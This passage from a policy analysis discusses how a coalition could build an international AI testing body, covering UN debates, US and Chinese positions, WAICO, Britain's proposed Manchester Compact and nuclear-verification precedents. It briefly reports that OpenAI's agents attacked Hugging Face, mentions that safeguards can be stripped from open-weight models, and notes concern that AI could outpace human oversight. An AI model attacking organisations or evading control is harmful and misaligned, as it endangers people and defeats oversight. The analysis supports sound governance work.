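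A company could invite inspectors voluntarily, but it would decide which buildings they saw. Without stronger powers, the body could add a separate field to its reporting template for claims that rest only on the developer's word. A foreign regulator could then see that an evaluator had confirmed the test score, but that no one outside the company had confirmed how many models it was training.

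## Can such a body work without the United States and China?

Most frontier models come from American or Chinese companies, so evaluators elsewhere depend heavily on what those companies and their governments allow. Both countries are permanent members of the UN Security Council, which held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council, and China's ambassador presented Beijing's view.

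### What companies and the two powers want

OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. According to Xinhua, Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

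Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also be able to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and would share tests for misuse and loss of control.

Common tests would help a careful company because its rivals would have to bear the same costs. They could also protect the market leaders, who can afford large testing teams. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) took a warning from Anthropic seriously but rejected using it as a pretext to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

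Although OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, Hugging Face, two months earlier, Clément Delangue warned the Council against making decisions out of fear. He argued that describing AI in human terms and with science-fiction imagery frightens the public. He saw a greater danger in unequal access: attackers may have stronger AI than defenders, and a few companies and countries may have far more of it than anyone else. He therefore wanted wider use of open-source tools. Hugging Face hosts open models and would benefit commercially, but the argument matters for a testing body because a laboratory can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission. A criminal can do the same, and can also remove the model's safeguards.

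Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. He argued that exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides hold back progress, and could split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together. According to Xinhua's Chinese report of the speech, he also called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Fu wanted open-source development, a larger say for developing countries, and closer alignment of national rules and technical standards, with the UN as the main channel.

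In another Council debate on 24 November, Fu opposed stretching national security too far and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). These remarks seem to be aimed at American controls on chip exports. China also has an interest in open source, because many of its strongest models are open-weight. The concern about incompatible standards is reasonable despite these interests. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But China has not had to show how much oversight it would accept, because the United States rejects the idea altogether.

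The day before the September meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", while watching it closely and maintaining America's lead safely and responsibly, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

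Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit in February, saying that AI adoption can't lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP report in SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In the same speech, he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasted global governance with "real AI sovereignty", which it said American technology would help allies achieve.

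A good argument supports this position. Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but not an international secretariat. If each country makes its own rules, others can also see which rules work, whereas a mistake in a global rule affects everyone at once.

President Macron of France drew a different conclusion from the same concern for sovereignty. In the General Assembly debate, he said that every region should have its own computing power and models, and be able to independently check the systems it uses. A country that buys an American model but can't test it has to trust the seller. The American position also allows for technical work. The United States belongs to the Network, and much of the Network's July guidance came from an American draft. Washington would be more likely to accept a body that described its work as measurement rather than governance.

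### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China already has its own organisation, WAICO, based in Shanghai. Fu told the Council that it is the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited other countries to join its 38 founding members.

China's original proposal gave WAICO three aims: cooperation on innovation, help for countries that are falling behind, and coordinated governance. Coordinated governance includes aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards, so it overlaps with the four functions, and members could use it to adopt a common vocabulary or a reporting template. WAICO's early plans for training, joint research and matching countries with suppliers are closer to development aid than to safety testing, though they could still produce people who can run evaluations.

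A country could belong to both WAICO and another AI body, as many countries belong to several development banks. Problems would arise if the two bodies published different tests for the same ability and each accepted only its own results. They could avoid this by running a joint interlaboratory comparison on an open-weight model, with laboratories from both memberships. Neither side would have to show the other a secret model or accept the other's rules.

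WAICO also makes China's position harder to interpret. Chinese officials want the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, but they have set up an organisation outside it in which China has an early advantage. They could reply that Western countries did the same with the Network, which China isn't in.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In September he called Britain an "honest broker" because of UK AISI's expertise and the country's ties with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also mentioned India, Brazil, the Commonwealth and the Pacific trade agreement CPTPP in his speech to the General Assembly, according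 to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

The compact is still an outline. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
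- AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails correspond to reporting and safety testing. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, which could cover terms and measurement. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the principles would help because "then we are all talking the same language". He also suggested that independent experts could work inside AI companies, according to the transcript the MP Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

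Burnham's immediate reason was a letter from UK AISI, whose staff believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne asked whether companies would accept the four principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies and that even some of their people thought intervention was necessary. So there is some support for rules, but a company can support rules in general and still refuse to show an evaluator its training records.

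The compact would also have to fit with what the G20 has already agreed. On 2 September, ministers meeting in North Carolina adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies and a statement on innovation. The principles advise governments to rely on each industry's existing rules where they can, and to write new ones only for "novel considerations", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported that the American hosts had pressed members to avoid new rules for AI. Kratsios said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators, according to Gökkoyun's *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026). The Manchester Compact would need at least some harmonised duties, such as a common deadline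 for incident reports.

The two texts could still be compatible. Kratsios gave delivery drones as an example of a technology that needed new rules because the people who wrote the old ones had not foreseen it. AI that designs its own successor seems at least as new. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists "AI for standards and standards for AI" as one of the statement's six themes, so Britain could present a glossary or a reference test as a continuation of American work.

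China's delegate to the same meeting, vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua, also supported international AI standards but wanted the UN to take the lead in writing them, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. The two powers thus disagree more about where technical standards should be written and what they are for than about whether to have them.

The G20 works by consensus, so either power could block the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. A compact signed by the whole G20 does need both, but the technical work that supports it depends on them less, because Britain could continue it with fewer countries if the talks failed.

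Two other weaknesses are within Britain's control. The government is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If no agreement follows, UK AISI will still depend on companies' consent. The G20 also has no permanent secretariat, and another country will take over the presidency after 2027. When G20 leaders met in London in April 2009 during the financial crisis, they turned a small forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which has a wider membership and permanent staff. Britain could propose something similar for the Network but hasn't yet done so. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament on 27 November that full details of Britain's G20 priorities would follow the Miami summit (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*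 (2026)).

### The four functions without either power

Other countries increasingly see a need to work together, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). They could start, for example, with the Network's nine members other than the United States. The nine include the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea, and together they have a larger economy than the United States.

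**Agreeing terms** doesn't require access to anyone's models. The coalition could publish a glossary, use it in its members' laws and maintain a table matching its terms to American and Chinese ones. Companies that sell in member countries would have to learn the definitions. The coalition could also submit them to ISO/IEC, where American and Chinese experts already sit on the same committee. Going through ISO/IEC would be slower, but it might prevent a second glossary.

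**Making measurements comparable** is also possible, because laboratories can compare their methods on any model they all have. What they can learn about the most advanced models depends on how they get access:

| What evaluators want to test | Typical American closed model | Typical Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The version customers use | Yes, through a paid account, within the company's terms | Yes, by downloading it |
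| A version without safeguards | Only if the developer supplies it | Often, because testers can remove the safeguards |
| The model before release | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Models the company only uses internally | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |

Chinese models may therefore be easier to test than American ones, even though China's government takes no part in the Network. The advantage would disappear if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, and it doesn't apply before release, when a warning would be most useful. The coalition should keep copies of important open-weight models for future comparisons.

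**Reporting standards** depend on what the coalition can demand from companies. The EU already requires reports on models in its market, and other members could ask for the same form. A company that has written one report can send it to ten countries at little extra cost. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has to agree, though either could forbid its companies to share particular details. A developer that only publishes model weights online may also have no office in a member country to fill in the form.

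**Coordinating safety testing** would suffer most from their absence. The coalition could agree on a minimum standard, test released models and keep a model off its market until testing was finished. But it could not force an American or Chinese company to give testers access to a model used only inside the company. If the White House's testing framework turns out to bar companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments, the coalition would learn about the most capable American models only when they were released.

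How much harm the absence of the United States or China would do also depends on the form of the body. Either country could veto an AI agency in the Security Council, but not in the General Assembly, and the UN's Scientific Panel began work even though the United States objected to how officials had chosen its members. But the two countries together pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget. A small secretariat funded by the coalition alone would be safer from a funding dispute, though it would have less claim to speak for the world.

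### Markets, chips and expertise

The coalition's most obvious leverage is access to its customers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). He also wants licensing and a halt to recursive self-improvement, which go well beyond minimum testing requirements.

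The coalition's market gives it enough leverage to require reports and tests, but may not give it enough to limit research. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year in the coalition's countries, and a new model would raise that by 20%, or $1 billion. Waiting four weeks for testers to finish would cost about $77 million ($1 billion × 4/52), and helping them might cost another $20 million. Leaving the market would cost $5 billion a year, so the company should accept the tests. But if the coalition asked it to stop using AI to develop its next model, and the company expected to lose its lead as a result, it might well prefer to leave.

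A company can also delay releasing its products in a market instead of leaving it. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. Users there may blame their own regulators for the delay. The US government could respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over European rules for technology companies. A small country acting alone would probably give in, which is a reason for the coalition's members to adopt the same requirement on the same day.

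Parts of the chip supply chain are in coalition countries too. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. But this leverage is hard to use. ASML makes key parts of its machines in California, so Washington can also restrict the machines' sale. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, so it can't threaten to cut off those sales. Withholding memory from American companies would hurt Korean exporters and invite retaliation, which is a lot to risk for a reporting template. The suppliers could be more useful as sources of information, since their sales records show where new computing power is going.

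Expertise is probably the leverage that would cause the least resentment. Companies have a reason to work with testers who find faults their own staff missed, and OpenAI says UK AISI has found such faults. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, which would be worth most to those that can't afford their own laboratory. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't say how much goes to each. But a developer that dislikes the results can end a voluntary arrangement, and the institute can't prevent that through expertise alone.

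### Objections and replies

American officials have reason to worry about sovereignty even if the body's texts are voluntary. The EU learned from the sardines case that an international standard can limit what a government may do under trade law. Under tacit acceptance, a state can also be bound if it misses the deadline to object. The four functions leave decisions about models to national authorities, but the founders would have to protect that authority in the body's founding text. They could state that a glossary or test creates no obligation until a country adopts it, and that a country may always set a stricter requirement. These terms would make the body weaker, but the United States might not later join without them.

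The objection about innovation is partly about cost. A shared test can reduce costs if countries accept each other's results, as in the example of one model in three countries. But if the coalition adds a test that the United States and China ignore, developers have one more test to take. Delangue's concern is harder to address. Rules that large closed companies can meet may be impossible for a group that publishes open weights, because it can't monitor users or withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. The alert level would exempt most open projects from the full tests, but not the most capable ones.

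A coalition without either power could also become the "small circle" that Fu warned about. If the coalition, the United States and WAICO each used their own definitions and tests, developers would face three systems and governments would struggle to compare warnings. Open membership and published methods would help, as would inviting Chinese laboratories to repeat a test on a public model, even while China's government stays out. The coalition should avoid sharing unreleased models or details of vulnerabilities in such tests, since either power might use them.

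Waiting for both powers might not prevent rival blocs either. WAICO and American testing rules already exist. On 24 November, Secretary-General Guterres again asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). If no one starts on these, companies and national offices will keep writing their own, which will become harder to change as more laws cite them.

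### When rivals have worked together

Rival powers have often cooperated on technical questions, and the closest parallel to AI measurement comes from nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected Soviet violations, but the two sides could not settle the question from a distance, because the same seismic signal can come from explosions of different sizes in different kinds of rock. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect in 1990 with stronger verification rules. American and Chinese evaluators could start by testing the same open-weight AI model side by side, which would reveal far fewer secrets than a visit to a nuclear test site.

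Countries outside the two blocs helped to prepare for a wider ban. From 1976, a group of scientific experts proposed by Sweden, with American and Soviet members, worked out how to exchange seismic data. Their work led to the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. That treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China signed but didn't ratify it. The system runs anyway, with about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and it detected all of North Korea's announced tests. It is the best evidence that technical work can continue despite a political deadlock. But both powers helped to build the system, and foreign stations can record seismic waves without anyone's permission, while a company can refuse to let a foreign institute test its model.

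Mobile phone standards are a more recent case. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, some American engineers participated less in 5G standards meetings because they were unsure whether they could still discuss the technology with Huawei present. The US Commerce Department changed its rules in June 2020 to let them share technology for standards work, since staying away would have left more of the decisions to Huawei. American officials might eventually join an AI body they had refused to help create for the same reason, if its tests began to affect what American companies could sell.

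Cooperation can succeed without removing a serious danger. The Soviet Union proposed the WHO's campaign against smallpox and supplied it with vaccine, and Soviet and American experts worked on it together. The last natural case occurred in 1977. During the same years, Soviet scientists were secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. A country could likewise participate honestly in comparisons of public AI models while hiding a military one.

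A coalition can also set a rule that the largest powers reject. Canada led the push for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries joined without the United States, China or Russia. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped. But several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland, began to leave the treaty in 2025 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted it. AI companies and governments could likewise abandon burdensome limits if they thought a rival outside the agreement was pulling ahead. They would have less reason to abandon a glossary or a reference test, because using one is little burden and doesn't help the rival.

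Stronger commitments may have to wait for a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that only a crisis may make rapid progress towards global governance politically possible. The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, made a similar point, drawing a comparison with nuclear weapons and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

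If they are right, a coalition could use the time before a crisis to prepare. States agreed on the nuclear notification convention within five months of Chernobyl, partly because IAEA experts had published guidelines on notification the year before. A tested incident form and a set of trusted laboratories could be as useful after an AI disaster. Frightened governments might also cut contact and classify everything, so laboratories should agree in advance which results they will keep exchanging.
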